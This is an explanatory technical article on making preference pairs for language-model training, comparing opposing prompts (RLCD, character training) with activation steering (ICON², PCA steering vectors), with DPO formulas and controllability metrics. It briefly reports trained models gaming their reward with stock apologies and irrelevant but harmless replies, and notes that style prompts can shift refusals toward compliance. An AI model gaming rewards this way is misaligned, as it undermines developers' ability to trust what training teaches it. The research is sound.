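# Making preference pairs by changing a model's representations or its prompts: how well each method controls the difference

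## What is a preference pair, and what does it mean to control how its responses differ?

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model, after the model has learned to continue text and follow instructions. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same instruction that a person or another model has compared. The response judged better is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response. Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one.

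*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives several answers to the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?", and two of them can be used as a preference pair. The chosen response is "Regular exercise reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk." The rejected response is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." Suppose someone makes this pair to teach a model to be specific. Specificity is then the target attribute, the property in which they want the two responses to differ.

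The two responses also differ in other ways. The chosen response contains a medical term, the rejected one is slightly longer, and only the rejected one mentions well-being. Responses of several paragraphs can differ in many more ways, including length, tone, list or prose format, topic, agreement with the user, and whether they answer at all. A change in any property other than the target attribute is a side effect.

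Side effects matter because they can correlate with the labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a dataset that developers use to train reward models, which score responses as a proxy for human preference. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, annotators had picked that response 65.5% of the time. A model trained on such data can learn to favour lists even if no annotator cared about them.

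### The usual way of making pairs

Most people who make preference pairs sample responses from a model and rank them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest version, in which a model writes two responses to each instruction and people say which they prefer. A reward model now often replaces the people. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a convention in which the maker samples several responses from one model, commonly five, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of LLM-jp-4 still worked this way, drawing four responses per instruction and having a judge model score them.

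People who follow this routine usually keep the model, prompt and sampling settings the same for every response. *ICON²* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that changing any of these can leave superficial marks on the text, which the model may learn in training. When all three are fixed, two responses differ only because words are sampled at random. The person making the pair therefore doesn't choose how the responses differ, and only selects two of those available based on a single number.

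A reward score may not show how two responses differ. ArmoRM, the reward model that Chen and colleagues used for their sample-and-rank baseline, combines 19 criteria, including truthfulness, verbosity and code style, into one score. Two responses with very different scores might differ mainly in truthfulness, mainly in verbosity, or in a mixture that changes from one instruction to the next.

Researchers can control some differences after sampling by filtering or selecting responses, but they can't create a difference that the samples lack. The LLM-jp-4 developers discarded pairs in which one answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens (words or word fragments) as the other. Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per instruction and selected them by their position in the distribution of reward scores, such as two standard deviations below the mean, which let them set the reward gap within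 each pair.

How responses are sampled affects how they differ. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM takes its responses from 21 models at high temperature, which makes word choice more random, and its pairs differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model declines to answer. Community Alignment takes its responses from one model, prompted to write four responses with diverse values. These are fairly even in style and differ in content, such as how much they say about the environment. Movva and colleagues call the sampling strategy the likely cause. That seems right, but comparing two finished datasets cannot separate the effect of the prompt from that of using one model instead of 21.

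### What training takes from a pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a widely used method of preference training, and its formula makes clear why an unplanned difference can do harm. The older approach first trains a reward model on the pairs and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. For the model that best solves this penalised problem, the reward of a response equals a term computed from the model's own probabilities plus a term that depends only on the instruction. The standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences uses only the difference between two rewards, so the second term cancels. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

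$$
L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)
$$

Here:

- $x$ is the instruction, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected response.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.
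- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before DPO.
- $\Delta(y)$ is therefore how far training has moved the log-probability of response $y$ away from the reference model's value.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
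- $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 relative to the reference model and lowered that of the rejected response by 3, the margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.622, the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.622$, or about 0.474. Before training, the model is identical to the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693.

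Many different changes give the same margin. A rise of 2 for the chosen response and a fall of 3 for the rejected one widen it as much as no rise and a fall of 5. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a common implementation, notes that DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected responses less likely, not by making chosen ones more likely.

The formula also has no term for the target attribute. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a bullet point or a polite opening counts toward the margin in the same way as a correct fact. A pair also affects the model less as its margin grows, because the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues use for each training step weights the pair by $\sigma$ of the negative margin. This weight is 0.5 at the start, about 0.38 in the worked case, and under 0.01 at a margin of 5. If a conspicuous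 side effect is enough to separate the responses, the pair's weight may become small before the model learns much about the subtler target attribute.

Developers track this process with reward accuracy, the share of pairs for which the model being trained scores the chosen response above the rejected one. In DPO, this is the share of pairs with a positive margin, so three pairs with margins of 0.5, 0.02 and −0.3 give a reward accuracy of two thirds. A model can rank the responses correctly by recognising either honesty or a stock phrase, and reward accuracy does not distinguish between the two.

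### Steering by prompt and by activation

To choose how the two responses differ, a maker has to influence how they are written. Prompt steering does this by adding instructions to the model's input. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a simple case from safety training, where the developers use a system prompt (text placed ahead of the user's request) to get the model to refuse, then use that refusal as the chosen response. A maker can also generate both responses with opposing prompts, one asking for more of the target attribute and the other for less.

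Activation steering changes a model's internal computation without changing its input. A language model represents each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the vector and adds it back. This running sum is called the residual stream, and the activations are the numbers in it and elsewhere in the network at a given moment. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

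Many researchers work on the hypothesis that a property of the output, such as formality, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. One standard way to find the direction is to run the model on prompts that express the property and on prompts that suppress it, average the activations for each set, and subtract. The result is a steering vector $v$. During generation the maker replaces the activation $h$ at some layer with

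$$
h' = h + \alpha v
$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A positive value pushes toward the property and a negative value away from it, so one vector can serve for both responses in a pair. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, use a version of this formula that rescales $\alpha$ to the typical size of activations at the layer, and they apply it at every token. They steer near the middle of the network, for example at layer 16 of 34 in the model Gemma-3-4B.

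Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let $h = (2, 1)$, $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\alpha = 2$. Then $h' = (3.2, 2.6)$. The part of the activation that lies along $v$ has grown from 2 to 4, and the part at right angles to $v$ has not changed. This change to the activation is exact, but the later layers process the altered vector in ways that the formula does not describe, so an exact change at layer 16 does not guarantee an exact change in the finished text.

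The most obvious difference between steering and prompting is that steering has a number, $\alpha$, that sets its strength. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that prompting has no explicit way to adjust a behaviour's strength continuously. A prompt can ask for a "slightly" or "much" more formal answer, but how much each word changes the formality depends on the model.

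Some steering methods take their directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that approximates an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few features. *The Culture Within* (2026) writes this as $h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i + b$, where $d_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, $a_i$ is how active the feature is (zero for most features), and $b$ is a constant. Researchers can label many of the features with a concept, such as a topic or a tone, and *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) describes how to steer with these features.

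### Four tests of control

Controllability, in this setting, is how far the maker of a pair can decide what differs between its responses, by how much, and what stays the same. It comes apart into four tests:

1. The target attribute changes.
2. Other attributes do not change.
3. The maker can set the size of the change.
4. The maker can predict the result before generating the pairs.

Even the first can fail. Ong and colleagues built steering vectors for 67 behaviours in each of three models and kept only the 47 to 52 per model that reliably shifted the intended behaviour.

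*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to measure the second and third. It scores each text from 0 to 1 on several attributes, treats those scores as a point in space, and compares the movement a user requested with the movement that occurred. The paper studies rewriting, where the movement starts from a source text. In a preference pair, the rejected response can stand in for the source.

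Suppose the rejected response scores 0.3 on reading difficulty and 0.5 on length, and the maker wants a chosen response that is harder to read but equally long, with scores of 0.7 and 0.5. The chosen response instead scores 0.5 and 0.8. Its reading difficulty rose by 0.2, which is 0.2 less than the maker wanted. Chang and colleagues call this kind of error miscalibration and divide it by the requested distance of 0.4, which gives 0.5. Length also rose by 0.3, an unrequested change that they divide by the total distance moved, about 0.36, to get 0.83. Most of the difference between the two responses is therefore a side effect. The pair would still pass a check on reading difficulty alone, because that score changed in the right direction.

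Because the measurement compares the two responses with each other, it does not register a side effect that changes both equally, such as making both longer by the same amount, though the chosen response may still be worse for it. The damaging side effects are those that affect one response more than the other.

A numerical setting is not enough to pass the third test. Steering strength controls how far the activations are pushed, but the maker needs to control how much the text changes. To relate the two, Ong and colleagues generate responses at five strengths and fit a line to the scores. The fourth test is stricter still, because it covers what the maker can know without such a trial. If the maker can foresee a side effect, they can filter it out or balance it in advance.

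Chen and colleagues claim that steering a model's internal representations controls the difference between chosen and rejected responses more finely than opposing system prompts do, because prompts "may have broad and unpredictable effects". The second test covers breadth, the third fineness and the fourth predictability, and a method could do well on one and badly on another.

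## How are pairs made with opposing prompts, and what else do the prompts change?

In *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) showed how to make preference pairs from opposing prompts. They wanted cleaner labels more than finer control. They hoped to improve on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model writes two responses to the same prompt and a scoring model, often the same model, labels one as better. The two responses are often about equally good, and a weak scorer then labels the pair almost at random.

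In one of their examples, a user wants to ruin someone's reputation. With RLAIF, LLaMA-7B (an early open model with 7 billion parameters) wrote two responses that both helped the user, and the scorer gave one a 0.577 probability of being better. With opposing prompts, the same model wrote one response warning that the accusation was probably false and could do serious harm, and another urging the user to go ahead, so even a poor judge could label the pair.

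### How RLCD makes and uses a pair

1. The maker takes a conversation that has reached the assistant's turn to reply. Yang and colleagues used slightly more than 40,000 conversations each for harmlessness and helpfulness, and 40,000 story premises for a third task, writing outlines.
2. The maker writes two versions of the prompt. The positive prompt asks for the target attribute and the negative prompt asks for its opposite. For harmlessness, this can be as little as a note in parentheses beside the assistant's name, reading "harmless response" in one version and "harmful response" in the other.
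3. The same model writes one response to each version.
4. The response to the positive prompt becomes the chosen one. No person or model compares the two.
5. The pairs train a preference model, which gives each response a score. Training widens the gap between the chosen score and the rejected score.
6. Those scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

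Only the first four steps make the pairs, and a developer could use the same pairs for DPO. Yang and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it.

To widen the contrast, they also used the negative description for the assistant's earlier turns in the positive prompt. The assistant therefore appears harmful until its last reply, when it becomes harmless. The negative prompt reverses this.

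### Why the prompts should look alike

Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing the prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the target attribute, and the two should otherwise look as similar as possible. They reason that each prompt defines a distribution of possible responses, and that the two distributions should be far apart on the target attribute and close together on everything else. They advise spending more effort on similarity than on contrast because, in their experience, RLCD amplified even small differences between the prompts.

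The similarity rule applies to the prompts, but the maker of the pairs cares about the responses, and changing one word in a prompt can change many things in the response. Several of the 16 prompt pairs for harmlessness also named more than one attribute. One contrasts a "helpful, honest, inoffensive response" with an "unhelpful, dishonest, toxic response", so the two responses could differ in any or all of three ways.

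Yang and colleagues found side effects in their own experiments. Their early prompts often mentioned politeness, and the trained model quickly learned to open most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry" because this raised its reward. They then removed many of those mentions. In another experiment they limited the prompts to harmlessness, with contrasts such as "harmless response" and "harmful response", which differ by only one word. Even then, the trained model often gave replies unrelated to the conversation, since an irrelevant reply is rarely harmful.

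It is hard to tell how much of this came from the pairs. Reinforcement learning pushes a model toward higher scores, and a version of RLAIF whose scorer was given worked examples of harmlessness also collapsed into generic apologies. The main evaluations compare the trained models' outputs, so they do not measure how much the paired responses differed in length, tone or relevance. The answers to one test question hint that the paired responses differed in length. Asked what Thomas Edison invented, the model trained with context distillation answered "The light bulb," while the model trained with RLCD on "helpful" and "unhelpful" prompts wrote about 130 words.

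RLCD also has no setting for the size of the difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that PREADD, which adjusts how strongly a prompt affects the output, could provide one, but they did not try it.

### How well RLCD worked in 2023

Yang and colleagues compared RLCD with RLAIF and with context distillation. In context distillation, developers prompt a model to give good responses, then train it to produce such responses without the prompt. The method uses no rejected responses, and in this comparison it used the same positive prompts as RLCD.

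Human annotators compared 200 examples for each entry in the table below. The researchers converted the ratings so that the two methods' scores add up to 9, which makes 4.5 a tie. The model being trained was always LLaMA-7B, and only the model that generated the training data varied in size.

| Model that generated the data | RLCD compared with | Harmlessness | Helpfulness on harmlessness prompts | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
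|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | RLAIF | 5.62 | 4.64 | 5.88 | 5.97 |
| LLaMA-7B | Context distillation | 4.51 | 4.69 | 5.73 | 5.67 |
| LLaMA-30B | RLAIF | 4.71 | 4.50 | 4.51 | 4.76 |
| LLaMA-30B | Context distillation | 4.80 | 4.88 | 5.72 | 5.78 |

When the smaller model generated the data, RLCD clearly beat RLAIF on three of the four measures, though it only tied with context distillation on harmlessness. With the larger model, its lead over RLAIF nearly disappeared. In the 30B comparison, GPT-4 judged 1,000 examples and preferred the RLAIF outlines 64.1% of the time.

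In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the responses written with opposing prompts but had the RLAIF scorer relabel them. At 7B, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original labels in 76% to 89% of comparisons, depending on the task. At 30B the figure was between 36% and 55%. This suggests that much of RLCD's early advantage came from avoiding a poor judge, and that LLaMA-30B was already good enough to remove most of it. Judges in 2026 are far better, so these results are mainly of historical interest. They are also weak evidence about how well opposing prompts control the difference within a pair, and opposing system prompts did badly in the later ICON² test.

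The labels were also less reliable than one would expect from the method's logic. On 2,000 pairs that people had labelled, the RLCD preference model for harmlessness agreed with them 52.4% of the time at 7B, which is barely better than guessing, and 55.9% at 30B. The RLAIF models agreed less often, at 35.6% and 45.7%. LLaMA's "harmless" and "harmful" responses evidently did not differ in quite the way that people had in mind.

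### Recent uses of prompted pairs

Developers still use prompts to make responses differ, but often more loosely than RLCD does. For *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a Cantonese reasoning model in two sizes, the developers planned to label responses by prompt. They drew four responses to each question, two with the plain system prompt and two with an added instruction to be extremely detailed and comprehensive. They expected the detailed responses to be better.

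For the 8B model, a judge model preferred the plain response on 54.2% of prompts and the detailed one on 19.9%, with ties on the rest. By the judge's standard, labels based on the prompt would have been wrong more than half the time. The added instruction also lowered the judge's average score for the completeness of the model's reasoning from 3.017 to 1.705 on a scale from 1 to 5. Responses with no reasoning block automatically scored 1, so the instruction probably made the model skip its reasoning more often.

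It was a mistake to treat a prompt for one attribute as a prompt for quality. The same labels might have been fine if the developers had wanted to teach verbosity. They chose pairs by measured scores instead of these labels, but also required the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one. After DPO, the share of benchmark answers that consisted only of the requested letter fell from 70% to 10%, and the developers attribute the drop to this length requirement.

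Character training, which gives an assistant a consistent personality, also uses prompted pairs. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones. For each persona they wrote a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements describing the character. A separate teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the constitution in its system prompt and wrote the chosen responses. The model being trained answered the same questions without the constitution, and its answers were used as the rejected responses.

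These pairs are made without a negative prompt, so the prompts are not opposed. The chosen and rejected responses also come from different models, so any habit that distinguishes GLM 4.5 Air from the model in training, such as favourite phrases or typical length, also distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones. That may be acceptable if the aim is a convincing persona, but the pairs cannot isolate the persona from these other differences.

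Some of the results are hard to interpret for this reason. After training with the loving constitution, the three models became much more alike in which traits they preferred to express, and the average rank correlation between them rose from 0.44 to 0.87. This could be because they learned from the same constitution or because they learned from the same teacher. One of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 59.5% on WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning test, before training. Its score rose to between 67.2% and 70.2% after training on any of three personas (loving, devoted to human flourishing, or malicious). A gain common to all three is unlikely to come from the content of the personas. The teacher's responses could explain it, as could the later training on the model's own reflections and conversations.

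The *Index SLM Technical Report* compared the model's own prompted refusals with refusals written by people, and adopted the model's own. Both responses in a pair therefore come from the same model, but only the chosen response was generated with an added instruction.

Any instruction can affect a response in ways unrelated to its subject, for example by making the model perform a role. If only one prompt contains an instruction, only one response is affected this way. Opposing prompts largely avoid this imbalance, but they can double the gap caused by a side effect that rises or falls with the target attribute. Suppose asking for formality makes a text harder to read by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and asking for informality makes it easier by the same amount. The two responses then differ in reading difficulty by 0.2, twice the gap between either one and a response written without an instruction.

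### Measuring what a prompt changes

Chang and colleagues measured such effects by asking models to rewrite texts. They scored four attributes with fixed rules, so that errors could not come from a model acting as judge:

- **Reading difficulty** is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which rises with the number of words per sentence and syllables per word.
- **Formality** depends on parts of speech. Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise the score, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it.
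- **Lexical diversity** measures how long a text runs before it starts repeating words heavily.
- **Length** is the number of words.

Each attribute was rescaled so that 0 and 1 mark the extremes of ordinary texts. These extremes are grades 2.8 and 12.9 for reading difficulty, and 78 and 1,509 words for length. A shift of 0.2 is about two school grades or 286 words.

The test has 2,048 goals, 32 for each of 64 source texts. The texts come from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television recaps. Each goal is to change three attributes by 0.1 to 0.7 and leave the fourth unchanged. The prompt describes these changes in words, with "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for those above 0.5. The scoring uses the same coarse steps, so a model isn't penalized for not guessing an exact number.

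Let $z_0$ be the scores of the source text, $z^*$ the goal and $\hat z$ the result. The error $e = z^* - \hat z$ splits into a part $e_\parallel$ along the requested direction and a part $e_\perp$ at right angles to it. The three measures are

$$
\text{steering error} = \lVert e \rVert, \qquad
\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lVert e_\parallel \rVert}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert}, \qquad
\text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert e_\perp \rVert}{\lVert \hat z - z_0 \rVert}
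$$

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. All three are best at zero.

In the earlier example of reading difficulty and length, the maker wanted to move from (0.3, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.5) and got (0.5, 0.8). Miscalibration was 0.5 and orthogonality was 0.83. The steering error was $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.36$.

Orthogonality is a proportion, so it can be high even when the side effect is tiny. In the same example, a result of (0.32, 0.53) would also have an orthogonality of 0.83, although the text would barely have changed.

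Orthogonality can also be high when nothing outside the request has changed. If the user asks for an increase of 0.3 in both difficulty and formality, and the model raises difficulty by 0.3 and changes nothing else, the movement is at 45 degrees to the request and orthogonality is about 0.71. Since every goal in the main test asks for three changes at once, the test's orthogonality scores combine true side effects with requested changes made in the wrong proportions.

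### What the models did

Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for randomly chosen results. GPT-4.1 had the lowest steering error, at 0.429. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median orthogonality of any model tested, at 0.718. Larger models came closer to the requested size of change, but their orthogonality improved very little. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8B version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70B version.

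The clearest evidence of a true side effect is that Llama-3.3-70B usually made a text more formal when Chang and colleagues asked for a harder text without mentioning formality. The steering error was 0.404 for requests that matched this tendency, such as harder and more formal, and 0.535 for requests that went against it, such as harder and less formal. Pairs meant to differ only in reading difficulty are therefore likely to differ in formality too.

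The other models were GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini, earlier Llama 3 models, distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3. All date from 2025 or earlier, and no one seems to have published the same test on models released in 2026, so the exact figures may no longer describe the best systems. Orthogonality did not improve with model size, which is a reason to doubt that progress in general ability will fix the problem by itself, but this evidence comes only from the older models.

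### What helped

Of the three ways Chang and colleagues tried to improve Llama-3.1-8B, rewording the prompt took the fewest resources. They told the model to change nothing beyond what the user requested, even if the result sounded unnatural, gave it specific edits to make, or asked it to plan its edits first. Removing the warning against other changes and adding specific edits lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. In some versions of the prompt, the warning somewhat reduced orthogonality, which measures unrequested changes, but it also discouraged the requested change. Orthogonality stayed high in every version.

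The second remedy was best-of-N sampling, generating several rewrites and keeping the one closest to the goal. Four attempts with this 8B model gave a median steering error of 0.404 and orthogonality of 0.673, better than a single attempt by any model in the study, so the model could produce good rewrites but did so uncommonly. Each further doubling of the number of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031. The method also requires measuring every attribute that should stay the same.

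For reinforcement learning, the researchers switched to a simpler test that covers only reading difficulty and formality, and each request names one of the two. This test is closer than the main one to a preference pair with a single target attribute. The figures are means.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
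| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

The untrained model had few side effects here, mostly because it changed the text so little. On average, it missed the requested change by almost the full distance, and in 135 of 1,024 cases it copied the source text unchanged. Training to reduce steering error ended the copying and corrected most of the miscalibration, but orthogonality, which measures side effects, rose slightly. Training only for low orthogonality nearly eliminated side effects but made the requested change much less accurate.

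Training also nearly closed the gap between requests that matched the model's usual behavior and requests that opposed it, mostly by making results worse for the first kind. Mean orthogonality, where lower is better, rose from 0.216 to 0.322 for requests to move difficulty and formality together, which matched the model's usual behavior. For requests to move them apart, it fell only slightly, from 0.330 to 0.317.

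A side effect of the prompts can remain after training. For example, when asked to make a news story less formal, the trained model changed "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted" and added many filler words. The average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words, and the reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6.

### From rewriting to answering

Chang and colleagues measured side effects in rewritten texts, so their figures don't show how large the side effects are in RLCD pairs. A rewrite takes its facts, topic and structure from the source, so it is clear what leaving an attribute unchanged means. With opposing prompts, the model writes each answer from scratch. The answers may use different facts or examples, and one may decline the request. Random sampling would also make them differ somewhat even if the prompts were identical. The figures would apply more directly to pairs in which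 one response is a minimal rewrite of the other.

In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 12 style words that researchers commonly put in prompts for conversational agents, such as "friendly", "concise" and "expert". They had GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B reply to the opening messages of real and everyday conversations, once with an instruction to use one of these styles and once without any style instruction. They then used Qwen3-8B to judge which of the two replies showed each trait more strongly. Each comparison is structured like a preference pair with one prompted and one plain response.

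A win rate of 50% means that the instruction made no difference. Asking for concise replies lowered the win rate to 25.6% on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. Many of the styles also changed the length of replies. Replies under the "engaging" instruction were longer than the plain reply in 74.6% of comparisons, and replies under "efficient" in only 20.9%. Asking for expertise made replies seem more efficient, with a win rate of 66.0%, but asking for efficiency made them seem less expert.

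Some of this may come from the judge, since a model that associates expertise with long answers will rate short ones lower even when their content is sound. The length result doesn't depend on the judge, however, because length is measured by counting words.

Naming the suppressed trait in the prompt had mixed results. With Llama-3-8B, an instruction to be both concise and expert raised the expertise win rate from 28% to 71% but lowered the conciseness win rate from 81% to 48%, so the reply was no longer reliably more concise than the plain one. With Qwen3-8B, asking for "polite and efficient" replies improved both traits. Reversing the order of the two words did not remove the side effects.

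These results support Chen and colleagues' complaint that prompts have broad effects, but not that those effects are random. On average, concise replies seem less expert and harder texts become more formal. These patterns vary with the setting, however. Cho and colleagues found stronger side effects in everyday conversation than in task-oriented requests, where GPT-5-mini showed only weak ones and Qwen3-8B showed strong ones. Anyone making pairs this way would need to measure the side effects again for each model and type of instruction.

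Style prompts can also affect safety. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) reports that traits in a system prompt change a model's refusals even when the user's request stays the same, across several kinds of trait and several open models. Two prompts that differ only in the personality they ask for could therefore produce one response that refuses a harmful request and another that complies. If the compliant response were chosen, a pair meant to teach tone would also reward compliance.

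## How are pairs made by changing internal representations?

Chen and colleagues' method, ICON², also begins with opposing prompts, but uses them only to help find directions in the model's activations. The model then answers each instruction twice without a system prompt, once with its activations pushed along one of these directions and once with them pushed against it. The model also writes the instructions, so the whole dataset comes from the model that will train on it.

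The main experiments used the base versions of Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned both on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations, so that they could follow instructions.

### From opposing prompts to a steering vector

Chen and colleagues divide human preference into honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and a broader "general" criterion. For each criterion, they write a positive and a negative system prompt, such as "You are an honest assistant" and "You are a dishonest assistant" for honesty. The prompts for harmlessness have the same form. For helpfulness, the negative word is "helpless", which more naturally describes an assistant that can't help than one that won't.

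The general prompts are much longer. The positive one lists 14 qualities the model should have, including being truthful, safe, interesting and agreeable, and the negative one lists rough opposites. For questions that make no sense, the positive prompt tells the model to explain the problem, while the negative one tells it to answer anyway. The general vector therefore has no single target attribute.

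To turn a pair of prompts into steering vectors, Chen and colleagues do the following:

1. They take 1,024 instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and run the model on each one twice, once after the positive prompt and once after the negative prompt.
2. At every layer they record the activation of the last input token. A token's activation can only draw on the text up to that point, so the last one is the only one that can reflect the whole input. The model has not yet written any of its answer.
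3. They subtract the two activations. For instruction $i$, criterion $c$ and layer $l$, the difference is

$$
d_{i,c}^{\,l} = h_{i,c}^{\,l,+} - h_{i,c}^{\,l,-}
$$

4. For each layer and criterion, they run principal component analysis (PCA) on the 1,024 differences. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, called the first principal component. This becomes the steering vector $v_c^{\,l}$.

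Most of this procedure comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*. They asked a model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, and took the first component of the resulting differences. They usually needed only 5 to 128 pairs of inputs. For behaviours such as honesty, they recorded activations throughout the response, whereas ICON² records them only at the end of the input. ICON² also uses a fixed vector, which is simpler, but Zou, Phan and colleagues warned that such a vector pushes every input in the same direction, and they got better control by computing a new difference for each input.

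Contrastive activation addition (CAA), a related method, uses the average difference described earlier instead of PCA. Its paired inputs contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end (Im and Li, 2025, *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*). Researchers still commonly get vectors from contrasting prompts. For example, *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) uses prompts that ask a model to follow or avoid a user's preference. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) reverses the order of ICON² by learning steering vectors from existing preference pairs.

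### What the published formulas leave open

PCA finds a line, and a line has two directions, so $v$ and $-v$ are equally good answers. PCA doesn't fix a length either, though software normally returns a vector of length 1. Chen and colleagues give no rule for the sign or the length, and their conference entry doesn't include code. They say they follow the method of Zou and colleagues, who set the sign using labelled examples. Im and Li describe the vector in that method as having length 1.

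Anyone repeating the work needs to know the vector's sign and length. The wrong sign would swap the chosen and rejected responses. Doubling the vector's length has the same effect as doubling the steering strength. If ICON² uses vectors of length 1, a strength of 0.1 moves the activation by a distance of 0.1 at each steered layer.

There is a less obvious problem with the average. Each difference can be written as $d_i = m + e_i$, where $m$ is the average difference and $e_i$ is what is peculiar to instruction $i$. Standard PCA subtracts the average first, then finds the vector $v$ of length 1 that maximises

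$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (v \cdot e_i)^2
$$

where $n$ is the number of differences. The average shift from "dishonest" to "honest" has dropped out of this expression, although it is what the maker of the pairs wants.

Suppose two instructions give the differences $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. Their average is $(3, 0)$, and subtracting it leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. The first principal component is then $(0, 1)$, at right angles to the average shift. Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing the sign of every other difference. The differences become $(3, 1)$ and $(-3, 1)$, which vary most along $(1, 0)$, the intended direction.

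*Two bugs in repeng*, a blog post by bamdad, describes an extreme case in a software library for making steering vectors. When the positive prompt was the same in every pair, the first component exactly matched the main variation among the negative prompts and had almost nothing to do with the intended concept. PCA can also do badly in less extreme cases. Im and Li compared methods on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, and CAA beat PCA on all of them. For corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, the model gave the intended answer an average probability of 85.7% with CAA and 64.3% with PCA. They also proved that, measured by mean squared distance, the average difference is the best single vector for moving negative activations onto their positive partners.

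The formulas and pseudocode for ICON² contain no sign reversal. Chen and colleagues may have used it anyway, since they followed Zou and colleagues, and their vectors depend very little on which instructions were chosen. Vectors from samples of Alpaca, and from two other datasets, had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with those from the full Alpaca dataset at every steered layer, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The procedure therefore finds a stable direction, but a direction that mixed honesty with a particular tone could be just as stable.

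### Cutting a million instructions to 100,000

A chat model normally receives a user's message inside a template. Chen and colleagues gave the model only the part of the template before the message, and the model continued by writing a message itself. They repeated this to produce a million English instructions.

They then score each instruction against each criterion. If $h_i^{\,l}$ is the activation for instruction $i$ at layer $l$, and the model has $N$ layers, the score is the average dot product with the steering vectors:

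$$
s_{i,c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} h_i^{\,l} \cdot v_c^{\,l}
$$

They assign each instruction its highest-scoring criterion and use that score to decide whether to keep the instruction. They kept 100,000 instructions, using 98,000 for training and 2,000 for validation. For example, they say a question about the model number of Xiaomi's latest phone mainly trains honesty, while a request for quicksort code mainly trains helpfulness.

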